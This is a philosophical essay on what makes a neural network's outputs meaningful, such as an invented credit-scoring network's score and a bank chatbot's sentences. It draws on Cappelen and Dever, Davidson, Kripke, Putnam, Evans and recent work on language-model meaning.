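# What gives an AI system's output its meaning, and whether contentful reasons lie behind it

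## What is being asked: a credit score and the reasons behind it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that turn lists of numbers into other numbers, using settings that a training procedure has adjusted over many examples. Banks use them to score loan applicants, doctors use them to classify skin lesions, and many people use them to write text. People usually treat the results as statements, such as that an applicant is a bad risk or that a mole is probably malignant. Philosophers have asked what justifies this. What makes a network's output, whether a number or a sentence, about anything in the world? And was the result produced by something inside the network that was itself about the applicant or the mole, or did the network only do arithmetic?

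In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2021) raise both questions with an invented case. Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. She fills in her financial history, gives the bank her social media passwords and lets it look up her credit score. A few minutes later she gets a message saying that the bank has declined her application because her score is 550, which counts as very poor. No human took a direct part in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit computed the score, and another part of the system refused the mortgage based on that score.

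Lucie has three questions:

1. What does the "550" mean?
2. What *makes* it mean that?
3. How did the 550 come out of other meaningful considerations, such as her income or her record of payments?

The bank immediately answers Lucie's first question, saying that the number represents how creditworthy she is. It answers the second with a long account of how SmartCredit works and how its designers trained it. It has more trouble with the third. Lucie points to one unit in the middle of the network, whose first output for her case is 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole is informative. She then asks whether her score was due to her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows several fans of French film on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these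 items appears in the input, but it can't tell her how any of them counted toward the score.

She presses the point because she wants to know what to change before she applies again, and whether the bank has treated her arbitrarily. The bank also has reason to want an explanation, since it will struggle to find SmartCredit's occasional errors if it cannot tell why SmartCredit gives the scores it does.

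### From a file to a number

SmartCredit's input for Lucie is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, including her age, her bank balance, her number of Twitter followers and the number of times she has "liked" a commercial post on Facebook. The network that receives this list has ten layers of 128 neurons. Each neuron is a small mathematical function that passes its output to every neuron in the next layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the output passing along it. There are 128 × 128 connections between each of the nine pairs of adjacent layers, which makes 147,456 in all.

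To see what the weights do, suppose two neurons in the first layer output 10 and 2. A neuron in the second layer that weights them at 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, while another with the weights reversed receives 2.8. Each applies its own function to the number it receives and passes the result on. The forward calculation repeats this process through every layer, from the file to the score. The designers built the last layer so that the score always lies between 1 and 1000, and for Lucie's file it is 550.

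SmartCredit began as a general-purpose network with nothing in it specific to credit, and training gave it its weights. The designers had a database of millions of old cases, each with a person's history and the score a human credit assessor had given them. They ran a case through the network and measured how far its output was from the assessor's score. One common measure of error is the squared difference, so if the assessor gave 620 and the network's output was 550, the error would be 70² = 4,900. A slight change of weights that moved the output to 560 would reduce the error to 3,600, so the training procedure makes changes in that direction and goes on to the next case. Cappelen and Dever point out that with other data, the same starting program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation or their favourite films.

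In this procedure, error is the distance between the system's output and a human assessor's verdict. No one ever checks the output against whether the borrower repaid, which leaves some room for doubt about what the final number measures.

A language model instead takes in text cut into short pieces and outputs a probability for each piece that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The first stage of training compares those probabilities with the piece that came next in existing writing. Later stages usually reward whole answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer.

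### What the number says, and what carries it

When the bank tells Lucie that 550 represents her creditworthiness, it attributes *content* to the number. A state or sentence with content is about something and represents it as being a certain way, so it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Cappelen and Dever contrast the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with the left sock that Alan Turing wore when he began his paper on computability. The sock has no content, so it cannot be true or false. On the bank's reading, Lucie's 550 has content, as the sentence does, because it is about her and represents her creditworthiness as being at a certain level.

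The *vehicle* is the physical or numerical item that carries the content. Here it is the digits on Lucie's screen or, behind them, the value that the last layer computed. Vehicles and contents vary independently. The same three digits on a hotel door identify a room, while a letter with the words "very poor" could give Lucie roughly the same information that the bank gets from the number. A representation is a vehicle together with its content. The distinction matters for neural networks because their vehicles are easy to inspect. An engineer can print out every value in SmartCredit exactly, but, as the 13,483 that Lucie picked out shows, this reveals little about content.

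Suppose Lucie is an excellent risk, but a clerk once entered a missed payment under her name by mistake. If 550 means what the bank takes it to mean, it is false of her. This is *misrepresentation*, in which a state has a content that does not match the world. The score is still about her creditworthiness, but it is wrong. Any theory of content has to allow for this, which is harder than it looks. If 550 simply meant "whatever causes a 550", its meaning would include clerical mistakes, and it could never be wrong.

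Misrepresentation is also different from the error that training reduces. If the number is about creditworthiness, an output that agrees perfectly with a mistaken human assessor can still misrepresent the applicant. The same output is accurate if the number is only about what an assessor would have said.

The question of what decides between those two readings belongs to *metasemantics*, the study of why something has the content it has. A semantic theory for SmartCredit might simply be a table that pairs scores with levels of credit risk. A metasemantic theory explains why that table is correct, rather than one that pairs the same scores with degrees of fondness for French film. Lucie's second question is metasemantic. Possible answers include the network's internal workings, its training history, the designers' plans and the bank's use of the scores. Cappelen and Dever favour externalism,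 the view that things outside the system help determine its outputs' content.

Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI developer, Alfred, who rejects the question altogether. He thinks "SmartCredit says she is a bad risk" is loose talk. In his view, the number means nothing in itself. It is the product of a reliable tool, and banks do well to act on it, as carpenters do well to use hammers. The reply is that nobody uses a hammer to find anything out. The bank uses SmartCredit to learn about Lucie, so it needs to know what it can learn from a score of 550.

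That seems right, but it shows only that there must be content somewhere in the transaction. Alfred can still say that all of that content comes from the people who build the system or read its output. Cappelen and Dever do not claim to have refuted him. They propose to explore how well an account can do if it gives the output its own content.

### Three things that "why 550?" can ask

Cappelen and Dever state the problem most generally when they ask what "makes it the case" that an AI system has a certain output. The phrase can easily be read in more than one way, which causes much of the confusion between Lucie and her bank.

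Someone who asks why Lucie got her credit score may want to know what caused it. The score was caused by her file, the model's weights and the forward calculation, and the weights were produced by training. The bank can and does give this answer in full.

It can also be a question about what makes the number count as a credit score, and a record of the calculation may not answer that. In the case of a signature, the movement of a hand caused the line of ink, but law and custom make the line a signature, and a complete account of the muscles in the hand would not mention them. In SmartCredit's case the two answers may overlap, because training caused the weights to be what they are and, on some theories, is also part of what makes the output about credit. This overlap makes the two questions easy to confuse, but a person could know every cause of the 550 without knowing that it was a credit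 score.

Someone asking the question may instead want to know on what grounds Lucie got 550 and not 700. To answer, we would name something like her late payments and claim that they counted against her through some state of the network that was about them. Such a state is a *contentful reason*, which means that it has content and helps to produce an output because of what it represents. Even a decisive cause of Lucie's score may not be a ground for it, as would be the case if an electrical fault turned a 650 into a 550.

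An output can also be meaningful without having any grounds. When a lottery machine lights up the word "winner", the player learns something true, though no consideration about the player led to the draw. The bank takes a similar view of SmartCredit. It holds that the final number means something but nothing on the way to it does, so the calculation is the only explanation of the score. Lucie finds this hard to believe, which is reasonable, but she doesn't yet have an argument against it.

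### Reasons why, and reasons for which

The word "reason" has several senses, which philosophers of action have distinguished for human beings. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives three kinds. A *normative* reason counts in favour of an action. A *motivating* reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts. An *explanatory* reason explains why the person acted, whether or not it also favoured the action or moved the person to it.

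The philosopher Maria Alvarez, in the original version of that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, uses an example to distinguish motivating reasons from explanatory ones. John finds out that Peter has betrayed him, and punches him. John's motivating reason is a fact about Peter, that he betrayed John. John's *knowledge* of the betrayal is a fact about his own state of mind. It explains the punch, but it is not what John holds against Peter. Whether John also has a normative reason, one that really counts in favour of punching Peter, is a separate question, and he may well not have one.

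The differences between these kinds of reason are clearer when the person is mistaken. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, and her supposed infidelity motivates him. But she has been faithful, so even someone who thought that infidelity could favour killing her would find no normative reason for it. The clerk's mistake could put a network in a similar position. An internal state might represent a missed payment and cause the score to drop, even though no payment was missed.

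Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues that these three kinds of reason are different roles, not different sorts of object, and that the same fact can fill several of them. For example, a nurse may cite the fact that Jess has an operation tomorrow as a reason for her to fast, and Jess may cite the same fact to a friend to explain why she is fasting. In other cases, different facts fill the roles. Fred's generosity explains why he gives to charity, but he does not see it as a reason to give.

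Alvarez gives the example of an explosion caused by a rise in pressure. The fact that the pressure rose is the reason why the explosion occurred, but it is not the *explosion's* reason for occurring, because explosions do not have reasons of that kind. Everyone agrees that there are reasons why SmartCredit's output was 550. The dispute is over whether the output is like the explosion, which has only reasons why it occurred, or has something in common with John's punch, which depended on a state that was about Peter.

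The score need not resemble the punch in every way. Philosophers use "motivating reason" to mean something that an agent takes to favour acting, and SmartCredit may not be an agent or favour anything. A contentful reason only has to be a state that, like John's knowledge of the betrayal, has a content and affects what happens next because it has that content.

### Having a reason and acting for it

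Suppose the bank finds a low income and a run of late payments in Lucie's file. Either would justify a low score. The best-known argument that the bank still hasn't found the reasons for her score of 550 comes from Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001).

Donald Davidson starts from what he calls a primary reason, which pairs a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, I want the room lit, I believe that flipping the switch will light it, and I flip the switch. The pair shows what the agent saw in favour of the action. But it does not yet explain the action, because a person can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. In an example from the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, I have two reasons to vacuum the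 house early: I will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. I may recognise both reasons and act on only one of them.

According to Davidson, the reason an agent acted on differs from one she merely had because it caused her action. How well each reason justifies the action can't distinguish them, since both may justify it equally well.

Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. For example, when we learn that a driver raising his arm is signalling a turn, we understand why he is raising it. Davidson agrees that we understand the action, but he doesn't think the pattern alone explains it. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and knows that raising his arm is the way to do it. These facts give him a reason to raise his arm, but they don't show that he raised it for that reason.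 If we take "signalling" to mean that he did, we have assumed the relation that needed explaining.

This is a challenge rather than a proof, since Davidson asks anyone who rejects causes to say what else the "because" could be. Many philosophers in 1963 thought that reasons could not be causes, but according to the history in *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. One of their main arguments was that causes fall under laws, which we establish by induction, whereas we can usually tell why someone acted without knowing any serious law. Davidson grants the point about laws but says that an explanation by reasons can cite a cause without citing the law that covers it.

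Only part of this applies to Lucie's case. SmartCredit may have no attitudes in favour of anything, in which case it has no primary reasons in Davidson's sense. But even without such attitudes, we can distinguish a consideration that would support an output from one that produced it. Lucie's income and her late payments both support a low score, but it's possible that neither made any difference and the score fell because of the French film fans.

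Causation alone is not enough either. Suppose a state in the network does represent Lucie's late payments, but the value carrying this content happens to be so large that it makes the program fail, and the program prints 550 whenever it fails. The state has the right content and causes the score. But any other value of that size would have done the same, whatever it represented, so what the state represented is not why Lucie got 550.

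## How training can give a classifier's output its meaning

Lucie also asked what makes her 550 mean something about credit. For some programs, a question like this is easy to answer. Cappelen and Dever contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether a number is prime. Such a program might divide a whole number greater than 1 by every smaller number from 2 upwards, then print 0 if any division leaves no remainder and 1 otherwise. A programmer can explain why 1 means "prime" by going through the code line by line. A prime is a number above 1 that no smaller number except 1 divides exactly, and the program prints 1 only when it has tried every possible divisor and all of them have failed.

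The bank can't explain Lucie's 550 like this. It can print out all the weights, but nobody can point to a group of them that corresponds to part of the definition of creditworthiness, the way the loop corresponds to part of the definition of a prime. The weights only determine what gets multiplied by what. If the column for Lucie's bank balance instead contained a film's length in seconds, and the number were the same, the sum would be the same.

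The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because the prime program's code shows only which numerals lead to a 1, while people supply the rest by using "7" to stand for seven and 1 to stand for "yes". But once we know what the numerals mean, the code gives us a good reason to read 1 as "prime". With SmartCredit, we could know what every item in the input stands for and still be unable to tell from the weights that the output means "creditworthy".

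### Meaning from outside the system

Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should look outside the network for what gives its output meaning. They compare the output to a coin. A chemist can find out what metal a coin contains but not what it is worth, since a perfect forgery contains the same metal and isn't legal money. The coin's worth depends on who minted it and on the laws and habits of the people who accept it.

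The philosophers who developed externalism had human words in mind. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knows chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on the other planet could have the same thoughts and images when they say "water". Yet she is talking about H₂O and her double is talking about the other liquid. Putnam also admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still meant elms, because other people in his community could tell the two apart.

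Suppose a film company trains a network on viewing records and, by an enormous coincidence, ends up with exactly SmartCredit's weights. If it receives the same list of numbers, it will also print 550. Reading that 550 as a statement about someone's credit would be a mistake, even though an engineer who compared the two networks would find no difference between them.

This only supports externalism if the outputs mean something in the first place. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing Cappelen and Dever's book in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, writes that an essential premise of the book is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human ones. Cappelen and Dever then ask how the outputs come to have those contents. Alfred, the sceptical developer, would deny the premise, and the coin example may even support his view, since coins get their value from people.

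Cappelen and Dever also want the network's own history to help determine what its output means. They think existing externalist theories are too specific to humans to apply unchanged, because those theories rely on people perceiving things, talking to each other and intending to use words in certain ways. They plan to keep a theory's general structure and replace the requirements that only a human could meet.

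### Kripke's account of names

Their main example is Saul Kripke's account of how names refer. Parents look at their baby and name her, which attaches the name to her. People who know her use the name in front of others, who pick it up intending to refer to the same person and pass it on. Someone at the far end of this chain can use the name to refer to her even if most of what he believes about her is false.

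Kripke extends the account to words for kinds. Roughly, people used "gold" to name whatever substance nearly all of the samples in front of them were made of. The word kept that meaning during the centuries when nobody knew what chemically distinguished gold from other substances.

SmartCredit doesn't fit this account. It has never seen a borrower, and nobody has shown it a risky one and named the property. It didn't learn "high risk" through conversation, and we have no evidence that it intends to use the words as people do. If anchoring requires a speaker who attends to a thing and decides to name it, SmartCredit's output isn't anchored.

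### Anchoring by score

Cappelen and Dever replace the naming ceremony with the scoring in training. The output they discuss in detail is the verdict "high risk", which is simpler than Lucie's number. Before training, the system gives that verdict more or less at random. By the end, it gives the verdict mostly to high-risk borrowers, because other outputs scored worse against the labels, which are the assessors' verdicts on the old cases. On the revised account, this history anchors the verdict to the property of being high risk.

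The rest of Kripke's account then has counterparts too. The weights preserve the connection after training stops, as the chain of speakers does for a name, and when the bank runs the network on a new file, it is like a speaker using the name.

The scoring procedure treats some outputs as better than others on particular cases, which sets a standard that a later output can fail to meet. A theory of content needs such a standard to allow for misrepresentation. The standard also keeps meaning from being too easy to come by, since many causal processes shape a thing without making it mean anything. A river cuts its bed, for example, but the bed doesn't represent the river. I think the need for a standard is the best reason to take scoring as the anchor, rather than just any cause that operated during training.

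### From "high risk" to "Lucie is high risk"

The bank can use the verdict only if it is about somebody. Lucie was not one of the training cases, so training can't have anchored anything to her. Here Cappelen and Dever turn to Gareth Evans and the idea of a mental file, a store of information that a thinker keeps about one thing.

Evans noticed that a name can come to refer to something else without anyone intending it to. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Europeans mistook it for the name of the island, and it became the island's name. In Evans's view, what we refer to depends on the dominant source of the information we associate with the name. Most of the numbers in the bank's file came from Lucie's life, so the file is about Lucie. If a clerk enters someone else's missed payment in it, the file is still about her, but it now contains a falsehood.

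That seems the right result. The idea helps less if the bank merges two customers' records in equal parts, since then neither customer is the dominant source. It's also not obvious whose file this is. A person keeps a mental file and adds to it over the years, but here the bank keeps the file, and SmartCredit only receives the list, does its calculation and stores nothing.

Even with Lucie and high risk both in place, we don't yet have a claim. A list with "Lucie" and "high risk" on it isn't true or false. Someone who judges that Lucie is high risk attributes the property to her, which philosophers call *predication*. Many of them explain predication as something a thinker does, which is an awkward start for a theory of networks. Cappelen and Dever appeal instead to a function that the system acquires in training. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their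 owners survive by pumping it. Similarly, training kept the weights that matched the verdict to the person whose file the network had received, so producing a verdict in response to a file has the function of attributing the property to that person. Hearts sometimes fail to pump, and the verdict can likewise be false. (The same idea might extend to states inside the network, though nobody scored those directly.)

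I'm not sure why function should explain only that an output attributes some property to someone. If training can give the output that function, it could presumably also determine which property is attributed. Kripke-style anchoring would then be largely unnecessary.

### Wrong labels and invented applicants

The assessors who supplied the labels will have got some of them wrong, perhaps by marking a few safe borrowers as high risk. Does the classifier's verdict then mean "high risk" or "someone an assessor would call high risk"?

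Kripke's treatment of "gold" suggests an answer. Even if the original samples included some fool's gold, the word didn't come to mean "gold or fool's gold", because nearly all the samples were gold. Similarly, we could say that the verdict means whatever nearly all the cases marked "high risk" have in common, and that the assessors' occasional mistakes don't affect its meaning. The verdict could then be false of Lucie even if every assessor would have agreed with it.

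This works for mistakes that are few and scattered, but less well if the assessors regularly marked down everyone from a certain part of town. The network can learn that pattern as easily as any other, and "high risk or from that part of town" may fit the marked cases better than "high risk" does. To rule out the first reading, we would probably have to say that the assessors already meant *high risk* by their label and that the network's output gets its content from theirs. That is reasonable, but it means that much of the anchoring happened before training began.

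Cappelen and Dever also consider training on invented cases. If the designers make up all the applicants, the samples include no actual high-risk borrower, so nothing plays the role of the gold. But if the invented cases are realistic and the network ends up with the same weights that real cases would have given it, it would be strange for its outputs to mean nothing.

Kripke's account again has some room for this. He allows that people can anchor a name with a description, as astronomers did when they named Neptune as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus. The designers could do something similar by describing what a high-risk borrower would be like. Or they may have met such borrowers and based their fictions on them, in which case there is an indirect causal route from the borrowers to the network. Both replies depend on what the designers already understand.

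### Two ways to penalise a wrong answer

The designers also have to choose a scoring rule. Suppose the network outputs the probability that an applicant is high risk. If the applicant is high risk, the *Brier rule* penalises the network by the squared difference between that probability and 1, and the *logarithmic rule* by minus the logarithm of that probability.

If the network gave this person a probability of 0.01, the Brier penalty is (1 − 0.01)² = 0.9801. If it gave 0.001, the penalty is 0.998001, which is barely more. (Cappelen and Dever use a version of the Brier rule that adds an equal term for the opposite outcome, which doubles both figures but doesn't affect the point.) Under the logarithmic rule, using base 10, the penalty rises from 2 to 3. The logarithmic rule therefore penalizes a network much more heavily for being confident and wrong.

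They argue that the output might mean either "high risk" or "bitcoin speculator or high risk", depending on which rule the designers chose.

As an invented example, suppose the old cases include ten bitcoin speculators, two of whom are high risk, and the network can't tell the ten apart. Suppose also that it can output only 0.001 for all ten or 0.6 for all ten, and that it does equally well on everyone else either way. The table shows the total penalties for the ten in each case, and what they would be if the network could output 0.2.

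| Probability given to all ten | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.996 | 6.003 |
| 0.2 | 1.600 | 2.173 |
| 0.6 | 3.200 | 3.627 |

The network can reach either 0.001, which the Brier rule favours, or 0.6, which the logarithmic rule favours. If the bank treats anything above 0.5 as a verdict of "high risk", a network trained with the logarithmic rule gives this verdict to all the speculators along with the other high-risk applicants. "Bitcoin speculator or high risk" then describes its verdicts better than "high risk" does.

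But under both rules the average penalty is lowest at 0.2, the true proportion, and the same holds for other proportions. Let *q* be the proportion of such applicants who are high risk and *p* the probability of high risk that the network gives them. The average Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope as *p* changes is 2(*p* − *q*), so it is lowest when *p* = *q*. The average logarithmic penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope is proportional to (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it too is lowest when *p* = *q*.

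A network that can reach the true probability for every kind of applicant will therefore do best with the same outputs under either rule. The rules favour different outputs only when something stops the network from reaching those probabilities, such as too few neurons or a training run that gets stuck. Real networks have such limits, so the argument still matters, but it applies to fewer cases than the jump from 2 to 3 might suggest.

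It also assumes that an output's content depends on the outputs that the network ends up giving. Without this assumption, the scoring rule changes how often the output is right, but not what it means. The labels are the same in both training runs, and they mark two of the ten speculators as high risk and eight as not. Someone who thinks that the labels fix the content can therefore say that the verdict means "high risk" whichever rule the designers used, and that the network with the 0.6 is wrong about eight people.

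### Choosing the theory that gives people the most knowledge

There are several versions of the anchoring theory, and the facts about training don't determine which we should adopt. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the one that maximises the knowledge of the people who interpret the system. This fits their earlier reply to Alfred, that the bank uses SmartCredit to find things out.

Knowledge matters here, and not just truth, because we could make every verdict true by reading it as "this applicant is a person", and the bank would learn nothing. Requiring knowledge also rules out lucky guesses. Suppose the bank reads the 0.6 network's verdict as "high risk" and believes it. It will be wrong about eight of the ten speculators, and it hardly knows that the other two are high risk, since it would have believed the same about them if they weren't. If it reads the verdict as "bitcoin speculator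 or high risk", it will be right about all ten.

That seems to favour the longer reading, but it depends on what the bank already knows. Suppose one bank asks every applicant about bitcoin and another doesn't. When the network gives its verdict on a speculator, the first bank learns nothing from the longer reading that wasn't on the form, but the second bank does learn something. So the most informative reading may differ between two banks that use the same network with the same history.

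I find this hard to accept because it would mean that a bank could turn last week's false verdict into a true one by changing its application form, though nothing about the applicant or the network had changed. One reply is that we use the tie-breaker to choose a general theory of content, which has to serve everyone who interprets such systems, so one bank's form makes very little difference. That reduces the problem but makes the principle harder to apply, since we would have to add up the knowledge of many people with different interests before we could say what Lucie's verdict means.

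### The programmer as the speaker

If the bank's habits can affect what the output means, one might conclude that the speaker is always a person and never the network. The obvious candidate is the programmer, who wrote the instruction that puts "high risk" on the screen.

One of Cappelen and Dever's cases helps make this plausible. In it, someone relabels the output of a network that detects malignant moles, so that it prints a murder verdict instead. The network still responds to the same pictures with the same numbers, and nobody would think it had solved a crime. The person who wrote the label, not the network, chose the words on the screen.

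But a doctor who found out about the change could keep using the machine. She would read the murder verdict as "malignant" and be right as often as before. There are two vehicles, the printed words and the number behind them. It seems natural to say that the words get their ordinary meaning from the language and the programmer's choice of label, while the number gets its connection with moles from training. If so, the programmer is the source of at most one of these contents.

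She also has never heard of Lucie and has no opinion about her credit. That doesn't settle the matter, because people can commit themselves in advance to the result of a procedure. Someone who signs a contract to pay next month's market price for wheat has agreed to a definite sum without knowing what it is. Still, he can say how the market will arrive at the price. SmartCredit's programmer can only say that by "550" she means whatever level of creditworthiness the network has learned to mark with 550, and this brings us back to training. (Someone who is tired of looking for a speaker might say that the output is only evidence, as a fever is evidence of an infection.)

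### A network that someone copies

Designers usually train a network once and then copy it to many machines. In an appendix, Cappelen and Dever discuss a network trained in Oslo to recognise ducks and then copied to a computer in Austin. No one has ever scored the Austin computer's outputs. If scoring gives an output its meaning, why would the Austin computer's output mean "duck"?

When a classifier trained in Oslo is copied to a computer in Austin, the copy's output presumably inherits its meaning from the original, as a child's use of a name inherits its reference from her parents' use. But on Kripke's account the child has to intend to use the name as her parents do, and a computer that receives a file has no such intention. The weights themselves might carry the meaning over, since they have their values because of the scoring in Oslo. Alternatively, the meaning might depend on the intentions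 of the people who copied the file.

Suppose a buyer in Austin wants to count geese and wrongly believes that the network is for counting them. If the history of the weights determines what the output means, his machine reports ducks and he misunderstands it. If his intention determines the meaning, the machine reports geese and is nearly always wrong. The first description seems better to me, and it is surely the one the people in Oslo would give him.

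Retraining may change what a classifier's output means. Suppose someone retrains a duck classifier on photographs of geese, a few at a time, until it responds to geese and ignores ducks. Its output then presumably means "goose", though we may not be able to say at which photograph the meaning changed. Similarly, nobody can give the day on which "Madagascar" became the name of the island.

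## Why the sentences of a language model mean anything

Suppose the bank also puts a chatbot on its website, and when Lucie asks about her application, it writes, "You missed a payment in March." SmartCredit's designers scored "high risk" against the assessors' labels, but nobody scored the chatbot's sentence against anyone's record. The language model behind the chatbot was first trained only to predict how existing texts continued, and the logarithmic rule penalised it for giving a low probability to the piece of text that actually came next.

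Suppose one of those texts contained the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". This is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If the model gave "incomplete" a probability of 0.1 at that point, the penalty (using base-10 logarithms) was 1, and at 0.5 it was about 0.3. So training pushed the model towards "incomplete", and who really proved the theorem did not affect the penalty.

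On the anchoring theory, "high risk" means whatever nearly all the cases marked "high risk" have in common. The cases in which training favoured "incomplete" might include sentences about arithmetic, tax returns and passes in American football. All they have in common is that "incomplete" came next. The output "incomplete" would therefore mean only that this word comes next, and it would count as accurate in the sentence about Peano. The chatbot's message to Lucie would be a series of claims about text, not about her payments.

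Even this reading fails once the bank starts using the model, because there is no longer a finished text to predict. The next word is whichever one the program picks, so the output can hardly be wrong about what comes next.

In later stages of training, human raters often prefer true answers, so the model's score depends a little more on the world. But Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, doubt that meaning depends on this, because models without such training also write text that seems meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that prediction alone can select internal states that track the things the text is about. That would help explain the meaning of states inside the network, but we would still need to explain the meaning of the words Lucie reads on her screen.

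Those words and the probabilities behind them are different vehicles, as with the relabelled mole detector, so the words may get their meaning from somewhere else. It could come from the conventions of English, a speaker's intentions, a causal chain through the training text, or the reader's interpretation.

A sentence's meaning also differs from what somebody means by it, and from whether anybody asserts it. Choir singers who know no Latin can sing meaningful Latin sentences, but they mean nothing by them. An actor who says "I have murdered the king" understands the words but doesn't assert that he has murdered anyone.

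### The ant and the octopus

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw him. Putnam concluded that the track doesn't refer to Churchill, although a person could use it as a picture of him. Writers on language models often have the track spell out an English sentence instead, but the ant still hasn't said anything.

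Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between these and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

Their best-known illustration is a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. Small talk goes well. Then the islander describes a new catapult for coconuts and asks for comments, and the octopus can only send vague praise. Later the same islander, facing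 an angry bear and holding only a few sticks, asks what to do. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The story is outdated as a forecast of what systems trained on text would be unable to do. Chatbots trained on far more text than two islanders could exchange now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that good advice doesn't prove understanding.

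But learning what a word means is different from producing a meaningful word. The choir sings meaningful Latin without having learned any. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words do relate to it. A convincing argument that the octopus understands nothing would not settle the second question.

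### The conventions of English

English speakers use "payment" for payments by a convention that doesn't depend on the chatbot. If Lucie's message is in English, that convention should give it a meaning. But the ant's track can also have the shape of an English sentence, so a string must need something besides its shape to be part of the language.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the right causal connection to existing text can give a language model's sentences meaning. They begin with the example of a page from a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it comes from the name on the page.

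A program that picks single words at random from a large body of text is a little like this photocopier. Lederman and Mahowald think that each word it copies keeps its reference. But if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", this is a fluke, and the string as a whole isn't a sentence. By contrast, a program that takes existing sentences and swaps one name for another might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false and may never have occurred to anyone, but it is still meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentences it receives.

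In their view, language models also preserve intelligibility. A model writes intelligible text because it trained on intelligible text, and if it had trained on gibberish, it would write gibberish. The ant's track has no such connection with English.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and give the same outputs as a model trained on our texts.

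That is plausible, but a photocopier would also produce the same copies in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally have meanings. So a machine can evidently pass on a meaning without detecting which meaning it is. They can reply that a photocopier leaves the author's text unchanged, while a model composes a new one. But the name-swapping program also produces new sentences, so novelty alone doesn't seem to remove the meaning.

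### What a speaker intends

Conventions often leave more than one meaning open. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example is "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Sita says the sentence because she mistakes the equipment for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is the equipment, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant.

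They think the point applies to every word. Any string of marks belongs to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker always has to settle on one, at least implicitly.

The philosopher Paul Grice made intentions central to meaning in 1957. He held, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to form a belief, partly by recognising this intention. To mean something in this sense, a chatbot would need intentions about Lucie's beliefs.

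Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even implicit intentions of the right kind. Models work on numbered pieces of text that often don't match whole words, and the same piece stands for "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment. Training rewards only prediction, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next piece.

The point about the bats applies only at the start of the calculation. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains that a modern language model turns each word's initial list of numbers into a new list that depends on the surrounding words. The two kinds of bat can therefore get different lists, although this doesn't show that the model intends to refer to either. The rest of the argument is not conclusive either. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea objects that a description of neurons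 firing in a brain wouldn't mention any intentions, though people have them.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that reference requires at most a minimal intention to use a word in line with its history in one's community. They leave open whether models can have this intention, which small children can have implicitly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, add that a model's words can refer even if the model has no intention to assert, persuade or deceive.

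So it is unclear what, if anything, the chatbot would mean by "You missed a payment in March". Whether this affects the sentence's meaning depends on whose intentions count. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves trace the meaning of a photocopied book to its author's intentions, not the machine's.

### A chain back to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen rely on the same kind of history. In their example, Luke first learns of Peano from the false sentence about arithmetic, which he then texts to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. As in Kripke's account, his word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If a model trains on the same sentence, its word "Peano" comes from that community too.

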